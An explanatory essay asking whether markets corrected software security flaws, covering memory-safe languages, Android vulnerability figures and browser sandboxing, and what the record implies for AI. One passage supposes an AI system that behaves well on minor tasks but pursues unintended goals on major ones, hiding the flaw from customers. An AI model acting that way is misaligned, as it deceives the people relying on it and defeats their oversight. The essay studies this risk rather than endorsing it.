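# Do long-run gains in software security show that markets eventually correct hidden flaws?

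## What would it mean for a market to correct a hidden flaw?

Software security is the work of protecting programs from attackers, who try to make them do things their owners don't want, such as hand over private files or run a stranger's code. Programs have always been sold with mistakes that make such attacks possible, but some widely used programs are much harder to break into now than they were twenty years ago. Commercial firms make many of these programs, so commercial pressure may seem to explain the gradual improvement. The same reasoning could be applied to artificial intelligence (AI), whose developers also sell products with undiscovered faults.

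The conclusion depends on what a market can do about a flaw that neither seller nor buyer can see. Economists and computer scientists who studied this question around 2001 had reasons to expect markets to do very little.

### One flaw, from mistake to repair

In December 2021, the volunteers who maintain Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to record events, had to fix a serious flaw in it. Log4j treated certain text in a log entry as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it. Anyone who could get such text into the log, for instance by typing it into a login form, could take over the machine.

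The mistake was a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what its owner did not intend. For years it had also been a *latent flaw*, one in a product in use that neither its maker nor its users know about yet. The specially written text was an *exploit*, working code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The corrected version that the volunteers released was a *patch*, a change that removes the vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that somebody uses or trades before the software's maker has issued a fix. The Log4j flaw was a zero-day because attackers began using it some days before the patch came out, when customers could not yet protect themselves by updating.

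In *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, Healey (2021) put the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions. He wrote that curious hackers and criminals exploited the flaw first, followed by state spies and militaries. According to research he cites, attackers have the advantage until the patch for a flaw comes out. Defenders then gain ground while they install it, but their effort slackens, and attackers regain the advantage over the long run on the machines that nobody updated.

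### Why economists expected too little security

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to weak technology. People sometimes date the field of security economics from his talk on the subject that December, though his later account in *Security Economics* is more complicated and includes a sabbatical alongside the economist Hal Varian and a first workshop in June 2002. Anderson and Moore reviewed the young field in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006).

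Part of the argument comes from the used-car market. In Anderson's version, 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car accepts that, so only bad cars remain for sale, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

In the original model, from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or less, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 3*p*/4, which is less than *p*. So nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to the buyers than to its owner.

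Anderson and Moore point out that buyers have no reason to trust a software vendor's claims about security, and that in many cases the vendor does not know how secure its own product is. Akerlof considered the case where buyers and sellers share the same uncertain estimate of quality, and there trade continues at a price that reflects expected quality. But he also noted a problem that remains in this case: when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group of sellers. A firm that paid people to hunt for latent flaws in its program would raise the average a little and collect almost none of the benefit. Flaws can therefore persist without any dishonesty, because nobody earns much by looking for them.

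Akerlof lists institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing, but each is weak in software. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, whereas software licences usually leave it with the customer, who accepts the program as is and gives up most claims against the maker. Anderson and Moore wrote that vendors had "succeeded in dumping most software risks". They doubted that the law could simply return those risks to vendors, because one flaw can affect a vendor's customers everywhere at once, and an insurer would probably refuse to cover a firm like Microsoft against such losses.

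Certification did not reliably identify secure products either. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays for the evaluation and chooses the laboratory, so it has a motive to choose the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory. Website certificates did worse. Anderson and Moore report Benjamin Edelman's finding that about 3% of sites were malicious, compared with about 8% of sites certified by one large vendor.

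That leaves brand names, which work because a disappointed buyer can go elsewhere, but software buyers often cannot. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs a great deal to produce while later copies cost almost nothing, and switching to a rival is expensive. These conditions tend to produce one dominant firm, so getting to market quickly matters a great deal. Anderson thought the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in such a market. A young platform also has to attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder.

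Anderson and Moore also say that platform vendors commonly ignore security while building their position, then add too much of it once they have captured the market, to lock customers in. A product that starts out insecure and improves after ten years is therefore roughly what they would expect, so its improvement doesn't refute them.

The remaining reason is *externalities*, which are costs that fall on people other than those whose decisions caused them. In 2000, attackers were taking over ordinary people's computers and using them to flood large websites with traffic. Varian observed that a user might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop the same machine from attacking Amazon.

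The best evidence that liability matters comes from cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones, yet suffered much less fraud. The European banks grew careless and stayed that way until they were hit by epidemics of fraud. Other differences between these banking systems could also explain the gap in fraud, but the lower American spending is evidence against the explanation that American banks simply bought more protection.

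### Three kinds of delay

Even if a vendor decides to look for its latent flaws, an attacker can still find one it has missed. In an example from Anderson, a large program has a million bugs, and a tester needs on average a billion hours to find any given one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10,000 times as long, or 10 million hours a year, will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours, but the conclusion is the same.)

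Researchers disagreed about how much fixing individual flaws improves security in practice. Anderson and Moore report Eric Rescorla's argument that, in software with many latent vulnerabilities, removing one hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another, and that frequent patching may even do harm, since attackers study patches to learn what was wrong. They contrast this with Andy Ozment's finding that different people tend to rediscover the same vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system. Ozment and Stuart Schechter also found that the rate of new discoveries in FreeBSD's unchanged core had fallen over six years. On that evidence, finding and fixing flaws one at a time does some good.

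Anderson also saw a way out of the arithmetic. If half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, then a better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) might remove all of them together. Repairing one flaw and abolishing a whole class of flaws are different achievements, and they take different amounts of time. Three measures keep them apart:

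- *Discovery lag* is the time from a flaw's introduction to its discovery by someone who will have it fixed.
- *Patch lag* is the time from the discovery of one flaw to its repair on the machines in use.
- *Remedy lag* is the time from the first known cure for a whole class of flaws to that cure's wide use.

The qualification about "someone who will have it fixed" excludes many discoverers. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a new way into Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans. Keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and the agency would get the credit for them. If the agency keeps quiet, the discovery lag continues. Any measurement of the lag is also biased, because it leaves out flaws that are still hidden.

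Patch lag depends mostly on the owners of machines and on whether the maker can reach them quickly. Remedy lag can last much longer than the other two lags, and while it lasts, programmers keep adding new flaws of the old kind. One example is MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file so that tampering shows. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020. Those 24 years are only a rough guide to the remedy lag, because Barak starts from the known weakness rather than the first good replacement.

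### The optimistic argument and its four premises

Few people, if any, have published the whole argument from software's record to AI. It is mostly implicit, and its parts appear separately. The closest statement of the AI half is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They predict that people will keep control of AI systems, mainly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They write that market forces will in many cases give developers and deployers enough incentive to prevent accidents, and that safety regulation should fill any gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a strong reputation for caution, leads the industry, while Cruise was about to close and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

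Barak rejects a more general version of this argument, which holds that as people put AI to more critical uses, they will pay for the safety those uses require, so that safety will "take care of itself". He grants the view "some truth" but argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly. Hanania makes a different optimistic argument in a 2026 newsletter, comparing the more worrying AI security incidents to crash tests on cars with the seatbelts and airbags removed. That comparison concerns how to interpret the tests and has little bearing on who will pay for safety.

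Put together with the history of software, the optimistic argument has four premises.

1. **Improvement.** Software became much harder to attack.
2. **Cause.** Market incentives brought this about.
3. **Survivable wait.** The damage done in the meantime was bearable.
4. **Transfer.** AI developers face similar incentives and could afford a similar wait.

The claim that software security has improved is the easiest to test. It gains support if attackers now need more time, money or skill to get the same access, or if whole classes of flaw have become rare, and it loses support if only a few products from rich firms have improved. Continuing breaches are less direct evidence against it, because an attacker who can't break the software may still trick the person using it. *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) summarises a study by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that found substantial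 improvement in software vulnerabilities and in several measures of attackers' operations, but none yet in the consequences of attacks.

The optimistic argument is most open to challenge on what caused the gains. A market corrects a flaw *by itself* when customers, competitors or concern for reputation move the maker to act. In other cases, someone outside the sale changes the incentives first: attackers inflict losses, researchers publish flaws, or governments impose duties. Moore (2010) lists four tools governments can use to do this: safety rules set in advance, liability after harm, compulsory disclosure, and liability for intermediaries such as internet providers.

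The categories can overlap. If a worm wrecks a company's network and the company then changes supplier, a customer has disciplined a vendor, but only because an attacker exposed the flaw. One test is whether the maker would have spent the money if nobody outside the sale had exposed the flaw or created a legal duty. Security spending that came before any attack or rule, and that won customers, would support the market-only reading. Spending that followed worms, publication or government pressure would count against it. One early result, from work by Ashish Arora and colleagues that Anderson and Moore cite, suggests that outside pressure mattered, because vendors issued fixes faster when someone disclosed a flaw publicly. The number of attacks also rose, though reported vulnerabilities declined over time.

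The same question applies to the self-driving example. Narayanan and Kapoor think the link between safety and commercial success was causal, but they also write that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, which a regulator took away. They add that market failures in safety are common without regulation, citing garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining among their examples. They are therefore defending a market backed by a regulator, which is much more plausible than defending a market alone, but much less reassuring to anyone who hoped regulators would be unnecessary.

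Judging whether the wait for a correction is survivable means considering the worst that could have happened as well as what did. If losses stayed limited because attacks were local and repairs possible, the premise is sound, but if capable attackers held back, software was lucky and nobody should count on that happening again. Healey gives some reason for concern. In simulations he cites, cascading failures became far more likely once 43% of machines had an exploitable flaw, and the dominant operating system's share was well above that.

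The comparison with software security holds for AI only if both the incentives and the flaws are similar. The incentives are clearly similar to some degree, and even writers who fear catastrophe accept this. In Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a set of imagined scenarios published on Cold Takes, companies need some level of safety before they can sell anything. The comparison is harder to make for an *alignment flaw*, a disposition in an AI system to pursue something other than what its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such flaws to show early, since a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. That is persuasive for a system that blunders, but much less so for one that behaves well in minor tasks and badly in major ones, because the customer's early experience doesn't reveal the flaw. Narayanan and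 Kapoor regard this sort of deception as an engineering problem for developers to detect during development and deployment, so much of their argument depends on whether detection works.

Who bears the harm also matters. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that the risk of human extinction is an externality. He gives the example of a developer who stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is about 8,000 lives, and hardly any of it falls on the developer. Krueger also describes a "ditch of danger", in which nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, but one that is useful and not yet trustworthy is very tempting to deploy. If he is right, commercial pressure improves alignment until a system can be sold, then weakens when the remaining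 flaws are hardest to see.

On how long correction might take, Barak compares AI with aviation, where the death rate per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, even though everyone involved had strong reasons to want safety. He does not think AI has 50 years. In Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he reports that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Evidence for the transfer premise would have to show alignment catching up with the stakes before customers hand over tasks in which a hidden flaw could do damage that no patch can repair.

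## How much did memory-safe languages reduce dangerous flaws?

Anderson's way around the arithmetic of bug hunting was a better compiler that would remove a whole class of flaws at once. Something close to that has happened in a few large products with mistakes in handling a computer's memory. *Memory safety* prevents these mistakes by guaranteeing that a program reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use. C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, don't provide that guarantee. *Secure by Design* (Rebert and Kern, 2024) dates the first report of such a flaw to 1972.

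Memory errors are among the most dangerous flaws. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, a guide for companies that build on Google's phone operating system, they account for over 60% of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities. They also make up the overwhelming majority of the zero-days that Google's researchers have tracked in real attacks.

### How a memory error lets an attacker in

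A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. A program that needs to store data asks for a block of cells and keeps the number of the first one, called a pointer. In C and C++, the programmer has to keep track of the block's length and give the block back ("free" it) when the program has finished with it, and the language doesn't check that either is done correctly.

A *buffer overflow* happens when a program writes data past the end of the block of memory reserved for it. Suppose a phone makes a thumbnail from a picture whose header gives its size as 100 by 100 pixels, at one byte per pixel. The program, written in C, reserves 10,000 bytes. If the file contains 12,000 bytes and the program copies them all without checking the length, the last 2,000 overwrite whatever is next in memory. If that includes the address of the code the phone will run next, whoever made the picture can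 choose which code runs.

In November 2026, Google fixed a flaw of this kind in the part of Android that makes preview images. Cybernews' *Google patches massive Android flaw* explains that an attacker might have used it to run code on a phone without the owner clicking anything. The file containing the flaw dates from 2017, though nobody has established when the flaw was introduced. Centrum.cz's Czech report *Google opravil v Androidu přes 200 bezpečnostních děr najednou* describes the repair, which added checks on the picture's dimensions and another check before the program converts a number that can be negative into a type that can't. Without that last check, −1 turns into the largest number the second type can hold, and any block size calculated from it is wrong.

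A *use-after-free* involves the right block at the wrong time:

1. A program reserves a block for, say, a video player, and stores in it the address of the code to run when the video stops. Two parts of the program keep pointers to the block.
2. One part frees the block. The other still has its pointer.
3. The attacker gets the program to store some data of the same size, perhaps a caption. The system reuses the free block, so the caption now sits where the player was.
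4. The video stops. The second part follows its old pointer, reads part of the caption as an address, and runs whatever code is there.

Each half of the program can look correct when read separately, which makes these errors hard to catch in review.

### What safer languages do instead

Memory-safe languages prevent overflows with a *bounds check*. The language stores each block's length alongside it and compares every position with that length before reading or writing. If the position is outside the block, the program stops. An attacker can still cause a crash, which may be serious, but can't overwrite neighbouring data.

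For use-after-free, the older remedy is *garbage collection*, which languages such as Java, Python and C# use. Programmers never free memory themselves. A background process recycles only blocks that no pointer can reach, so no live pointer can lead to a recycled block. This process takes time and can interrupt the program at awkward moments. Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that such delays are unacceptable in a phone's modem, which has to respond in real time.

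Rust, a newer language for the same low-level work as C++, doesn't need the background process. Each piece of data has exactly one owner, a variable in the program, and the compiler inserts the instruction to free the data when its owner ceases to exist. If the programmer passes the data to a new owner, the compiler rejects any later use of the old name. Other parts of the program can *borrow* the data, but either many borrowers may read it or a single one may change it, and no borrower may keep it after the owner is gone. In the video-player example, the second part's pointer would outlive the block, so the program would not compile. Rust prevents most overflows with ordinary bounds checks while the program runs.

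Rust's compiler can't verify some necessary operations, such as accessing hardware directly or calling older C code, so programmers can mark a passage as `unsafe`. Inside it they may do a few extra things, most importantly following a raw pointer that the compiler has not checked. Rust's other rules still apply. Programmers usually keep the unsafe passage short and wrap it in a function that safe code can't misuse.

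Rust's memory-safety guarantee therefore depends on how well unsafe code is wrapped in safe interfaces. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that Microsoft researchers using AI tools found memory errors in Rust's own core and standard libraries, on which nearly all Rust programs depend. In some cases, ordinary safe code could trigger these errors.

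### Android's figures

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (2025), by Vander Stoep, an engineer on the project, puts the 2025 share below 20%. The number of memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024), to a projected 36 in 2024, which Google's 2024 post estimated from the 27 counted by September.

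| Year | Memory errors as a share of vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors | Other vulnerabilities (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 | about 70 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected) | about 114 |
| 2025 | under 20% | no count given | n/a |

The counts matter because memory errors can become a smaller share of all flaws just because other flaws increase. The last column is calculated from the first two figures in each row, assuming that they cover the same set of flaws, and it suggests that other vulnerabilities did increase. But memory errors fell by 84%, and the implied total fell from about 290 to 150. According to Google, memory errors also tend to be more severe than other flaws and easier to reach remotely, so the danger probably fell by more than the total.

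Rust does much less to prevent the remaining flaws. For example, a program with no memory errors can still open a file without checking whether the user has permission.

The series covers changes to the Android platform, including both Google's code and the open-source code the platform takes in, but phones also contain software from the makers of their chips. In March 2026, Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack* reported that attackers were already exploiting a memory-corruption flaw in more than 200 types of Qualcomm chipset. The platform's improvement is therefore only partly reassuring for owners of phones with these chips.

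It is also unclear whether the fall will continue through 2026. Google's security bulletin for November 2026 lists 215 fixes by Centrum.cz's count, up from 25 the month before. Its total isn't comparable with the series because it covers the Linux kernel and five chip suppliers, but the jump is a reminder that these counts depend on how hard people look for flaws as well as how many exist.

### Why changing only the new code worked

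Android's programmers left most of the old code alone. The Android guide, last updated by Google in July 2025, says that C, C++ and assembly (a language even closer to machine instructions) make up over 70% of the platform, and that rewriting it all in Rust "isn't feasible". The age of the flaws helps explain why memory errors fell so far anyway.

People find and fix flaws as code ages, so most of the remaining ones are in recent code. Google models this as exponential decay, in which the fraction of flaws still present after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*), where *L* is the average lifetime of a flaw in years. Google's simulation uses an *L* of 2.5 years, so about 13.5% of flaws remain after five years, and new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. An academic study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which give a five-year ratio of 3.4 and imply an *L* of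 about 4.1 years.

Suppose a team's new code adds 100 memory flaws a year and the team finds 100 a year. With an *L* of 2.5 years, about 250 flaws are present at any time. If the team writes all its new code in a memory-safe language, after five years only about 34 of the 250 remain and the team is finding about 14 a year, without having rewritten any old code. Rewriting would be a poor use of its time, because replacing a thousand lines of five-year-old C++ removes far fewer flaws than writing the next thousand lines in Rust prevents.

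In Google's simulation, the code base doubles every six years and the switch to memory-safe languages takes ten, so the amount of unsafe code keeps growing for years. Memory errors still fall sharply by the end because the unsafe code gets older on average.

We can use the same formula to estimate roughly how much of Android's improvement the new languages explain. If Google had stopped adding C and C++ in 2019, that year's 223 flaws should have fallen to about 30 by 2024 with the shorter lifetime, or 66 with the longer one. The projected figure for 2024 was 36, but Google was still adding C and C++. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reported that only about 21% of that version's new low-level code was in Rust, and according to Vander Stoep, the net growth of Google's own Rust code overtook that of its C++ only in 2025. So the change of language alone can't explain so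 steep a fall, unless 2019 was an unusually bad year. Google acknowledges that its parallel work on hardening the old code may have helped.

Old code may also be less clean than the model implies. The average lifetimes, like any measure of discovery lag, leave out flaws that earlier search methods missed. Better methods are now available for searching the Linux kernel, on which Android is built. In August 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, published a chart of the numbered vulnerabilities fixed in each release. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the chart's figures as about 500 per release for versions 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. It lists the wide use of AI tools to search the code as one cause of the increase.

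These are repairs to existing flaws, many of them minor and not all of them memory errors. The chart doesn't sort them by age, so it can't show whether old code is worse than Google's model predicts. But at least one of the flaws Kroah-Hartman has discussed had been in the kernel's Bluetooth code for 15 years. Old code becomes safer if people keep searching it, and what they find depends on their tools. This objection does little to weaken the case for writing new code in Rust, which doesn't depend on what the old code contains.

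### How much safer is Rust, line for line?

Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before any public release. Vander Stoep calculates a rate of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The ratio is 5,000 to 1, which he reports cautiously as a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

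The estimate rests on a single flaw, so it is imprecise. If flaws turn up independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number extends to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. Even that upper limit is about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

The age of the code matters more. Android had 1.5 million lines of Rust at the end of 2022, so if that total has grown steadily since, the average line is a little over two years old. Under Google's model, a third to a half of the flaws in code that age would still be undiscovered, or rather more with the longer lifetime. Correcting for this might double the Rust figure or a little more, but the gap would still be several hundredfold.

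The C and C++ figure is harder to assess, because Vander Stoep doesn't show the calculation behind it. It is a historical average, so it presumably includes code written before today's testing tools existed. A fairer comparison would be with C++ that the same teams wrote after 2020. Google doesn't seem to have skewed the comparison by giving Rust the easy jobs. It says the early Rust components included the store for cryptographic keys and the system for running virtual machines, and that programmers would otherwise have written them in C++.

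The `unsafe` passages provide another check. They make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as flawed as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, and the density across all of Android's Rust would be 40 per million lines, only 25 times lower than in C and C++. Google found one such vulnerability, but it should have found about 100 even if half of the 200 were still hidden.

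That one was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust, in a component that decodes images. The Hacker News reports that it scored 8.1 out of 10 for severity and could have let an attacker run code remotely. Android's memory allocator, which hands out blocks of memory, had placed forbidden zones around the affected block, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead. Vander Stoep credits this older defence and says that Google is still trying to make the allocator mandatory on other manufacturers' phones.

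Google also decides which reports about its own software count as vulnerabilities, and it has a stake in the result, having given the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024. In *justafewbugs*, Li-Yates, a security researcher who sent Google 95 reports over a year, says it closed eight of them as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities and later fixed the code he had pointed to. Nobody has confirmed his account, and he has a grievance over unpaid rewards. If he is right, Google's totals are too low, but that would distort the comparison between languages only if Google dismissed reports about Rust more readily than reports about C++.

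Other evidence suggests the thousandfold figure is a little optimistic as a general rule. A press report of a talk by Kroah-Hartman, reposted by SoylentNews in May 2026, quotes him on one of the first Rust components in the Linux kernel, a small program that displays a QR code after a crash. The program received a block of memory and its size but never checked the size. He concluded that Rust was no "silver bullet", though he also expects it to prevent about 60% of the kernel's bugs, a figure that includes forgotten locks and unchecked errors as well as memory mistakes.

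There is good evidence that memory-safe languages greatly reduced dangerous flaws in new code written by experienced teams with other defences in place. The exact size of the reduction is much less certain.

### A security measure that saves time

Vander Stoep's more surprising result came from comparing Rust and C++ changes of similar size, all by Google's own Android developers, many of whom work in both languages. Medium and large Rust changes were about a quarter as likely as their C++ counterparts to be rolled back, or urgently withdrawn because of an unexpected bug. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. In 2024, Google had put the Rust rollback rate at "less than half" that of C++, so the gap appears to have widened.

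This bears directly on the lemons problem. A vendor earns little from security that its customers can't see, but it benefits from the engineering time it saves whether or not customers notice. If Rust saves money, competition could spread it without help from informed buyers, worms or regulators. The earlier defences had no such advantage, since many of them left the teams that adopted them with slower programs or higher battery use.

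The finding can't explain why Google began using memory-safe languages, however. Android's developers turned to them because of the rising cost of managing vulnerabilities, and Vander Stoep calls the effect on delivery "the biggest surprise". The figures also compare everyday work without random assignment. Developers may choose Rust for newer and tidier components, where changes go more smoothly in any language. The comparison also omits the cost of training people and building tools, which a smaller firm might take years to recover. The data do support the conclusion that a large firm that has already paid those costs has a commercial reason to continue.

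### Windows, Chrome and Linux

Android is the best-documented case and probably one of the most favourable. Google describes 70% as the industry norm for the share of vulnerabilities that come from memory errors. According to *Microsoft élève Rust au rang de langage de premier plan*, a French report from September 2026, Microsoft has also long attributed about 70% of its major security flaws to the handling of memory in C and C++. This share of known flaws doesn't show whether Windows has more or fewer flaws than it once did.

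Microsoft has gradually brought Rust into the Windows kernel. ITPro's *Microsoft continues its Rust mission with new kernel features* describes one early addition, in a preview version of Windows 11, which the company called a "small trial". By September 2026 Microsoft had made Rust a "Tier-1" language, meaning its engineers can use it with full support from first draft to finished product. But a Microsoft engineer writes in the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft* that "C++ still dominates after decades of development".

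In December 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior Microsoft engineer, announced a goal of using AI to remove "every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030." The Stack reported that he later clarified that no rewrite of Windows was imminent, and Microsoft told Windows Latest (2025) the same. Hunt's team is researching how to translate code from one language to another. C still makes up most of the Windows kernel.

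Chrome's developers have replaced the browser's parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format, with versions written in Rust. They chose parsers because parsers read files from untrusted sources, so attackers can reach errors in them unusually easily. The rest of the browser remains largely C++.

Rust stopped being experimental in the Linux kernel at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the kernel has 40 million lines of code, and ilSoftware.it's *Linux cerca più sviluppatori Rust* predicts that it will stay mostly C. Kroah-Hartman wants Rust used for new drivers and subsystems, but he told an audience of Rust developers to leave the existing C alone unless they maintained it. Android's version of the kernel got its first production Rust driver with release 6.12.

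According to the French report, Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, holds that the real safeguard is the programmer's skill rather than the language. The kernel is hard to reconcile with that view, because some of the world's most experienced programmers write its C, and Kroah-Hartman says most of its bugs are small oversights, such as a forgotten lock or an unchecked error.

Phone modems show how much work remains. A modem is almost a separate computer. It runs tens of megabytes of mostly C and C++ code and handles outside signals before the phone's main defences apply. Jacobs reports that Google's researchers have catalogued more than two dozen vulnerabilities in the Exynos modems that Pixel phones use, 18 of them severe. For the Pixel 10, Google added a Rust component that reads replies from the internet's address system. It takes up 371 kilobytes, at most a percent or two of the modem's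 code.

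## What did sandboxes and automatic updates add?

Most of the C and C++ code in phones and browsers will stay in use for years, and some of its flaws will reach customers. Software makers have therefore also tried to limit what an attacker can do with an unfixed flaw and to get fixes installed sooner.

### From one exploit to a chain

Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program, or a part of one, should have only the access it needs to do its job. The part of a browser that draws web pages doesn't need to read the user's tax records, so it shouldn't be able to. A *sandbox* is a restricted environment that applies this principle by limiting what a compromised program can reach. The operating system enforces the limits from outside the program, so an attacker who controls the program can't simply switch them off.

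Until about 2009, most browsers ran as a single program with all the user's permissions, so one exploit was enough to install malicious software. Chrome and others then split the browser into several processes, which are running programs with their own private memory. Chrome has a privileged browser process, which can reach files and saved passwords, and several renderer processes, which turn web page code into what appears on the screen.

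Suppose a user visits a hostile page designed to exploit a use-after-free in the renderer.

1. The renderer reads the page and runs its code. The exploit corrupts the renderer's memory, and the attacker can now run any instructions there.
2. The attacker's code tries to open a file on the computer. The operating system refuses, because a renderer has no right to open files. It can only send requests to the browser process.
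3. The attacker forges requests. To get any further, they need a flaw in the way the browser process handles requests, or one in the operating system's kernel. An exploit for such a flaw is called a sandbox escape.
4. If the escape goes through the browser process, the attacker has the user's own permissions and can read the user's files. Taking over the whole machine usually requires another exploit, this time against the kernel.

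This sequence is an *exploit chain*, in which each exploit defeats only one layer of defence. Patching any one of the flaws breaks the chain until the attacker finds a replacement.

Phones confine every app in a similar way, so an exploit against a messaging app reaches that app's data but not a banking app's. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, a technical post from September 2025, claims that the only system-level attacks the company sees against iPhones in real use come from commercial spyware, whose makers spend millions of dollars on exploit chains aimed at a few people. Apple is describing its own product, and it can count only the attacks it detects.

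Sandboxes have hidden flaws too. *Stronger with every update* (2026), by Google's Chrome security team, describes a sandbox escape that AI tools found early that year. The flaw let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files, and it had been in the code for more than 13 years. Anyone who found it during that time could have used it as part of an exploit chain.

Chrome's developers are still strengthening this boundary. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026), from the open-source project on which Chrome is built, reports that they are rewriting in Rust the component that controls what each renderer may access. They have also begun work with Microsoft on a much stronger renderer sandbox for Windows.

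### Keeping websites apart

The early sandboxes protected the computer from the web but did little to protect one website from another. A hostile page could embed a bank's page inside itself, and Chrome would often load both into the same renderer. An attacker who controlled that renderer could read the bank's page without escaping the sandbox. This became a serious gap as people moved their mail, money and documents onto websites.

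*Site isolation* limits a compromised renderer's access to other sites' data by giving each site its own renderer processes. The browser process tracks which site each renderer belongs to and refuses requests from one site's renderer for another site's cookies or passwords. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) describe in *Site Isolation* how Google rebuilt Chrome to do this, which took almost 450,000 lines of code.

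Chrome's developers planned site isolation as a defence against renderer exploits, but it became urgent in January 2018, when researchers disclosed a family of hardware attacks called Spectre. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. They discard the results of wrong guesses, but the discarded work slightly changes how quickly the processor can fetch some data, and a program can time those fetches to infer what the discarded work read. Code on a web page could use Spectre to read the memory of its own renderer even if the browser had no bugs.

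Browser makers first made the clocks available to web pages less precise, but attackers could build other clocks, and web applications that needed accurate timing suffered. Changes to the software that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, slowed some tasks by up to 15% and still did not stop some variants of the attack. Site isolation instead keeps other sites' data out of a page's process, on the assumption that the page can read everything there.

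Reis and colleagues found 94 Chrome security bugs from 2014 to 2018 that let one site read another's contents. Site isolation blocks such bugs by design, with some exceptions. Google received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the browser's rule separating sites in the six months before site isolation's release in mid-2018, and two in the six months after.

The drop is in the right direction, but the numbers are small. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a fall at least that steep about 3% of the time. During the later period, 14 bugs still let attackers steal images or media, which site isolation doesn't protect, and five more leaked information between processes through timing.

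The performance overhead was easier to measure. Google compared equal groups of Chrome users on Windows for two weeks in October 2018. Site isolation raised total memory use by 9–13% and delayed the first visible content of a page by at most 2.25%. Reis and colleagues write that the Chrome team accepted the extra memory use because Spectre was so serious and the alternatives so poor. Google accepted this overhead for a security benefit that few customers could have seen, but it made the final decision after outsiders had published an attack.

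Site isolation spread slowly to other browsers and devices. Mozilla began work on a version for Firefox in April 2018 and started releasing it to users in 2021 (The Hacker News, 2021). Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says that Chrome on Android, where memory is scarcer, isolates only the sites that users log into.

### Making a memory error harder to use

Other defences make it harder for an attacker to use a memory error to run code at all. The attacks in the previous section redirect a program to code the attacker chooses, and they work only if the attacker knows where useful code is.

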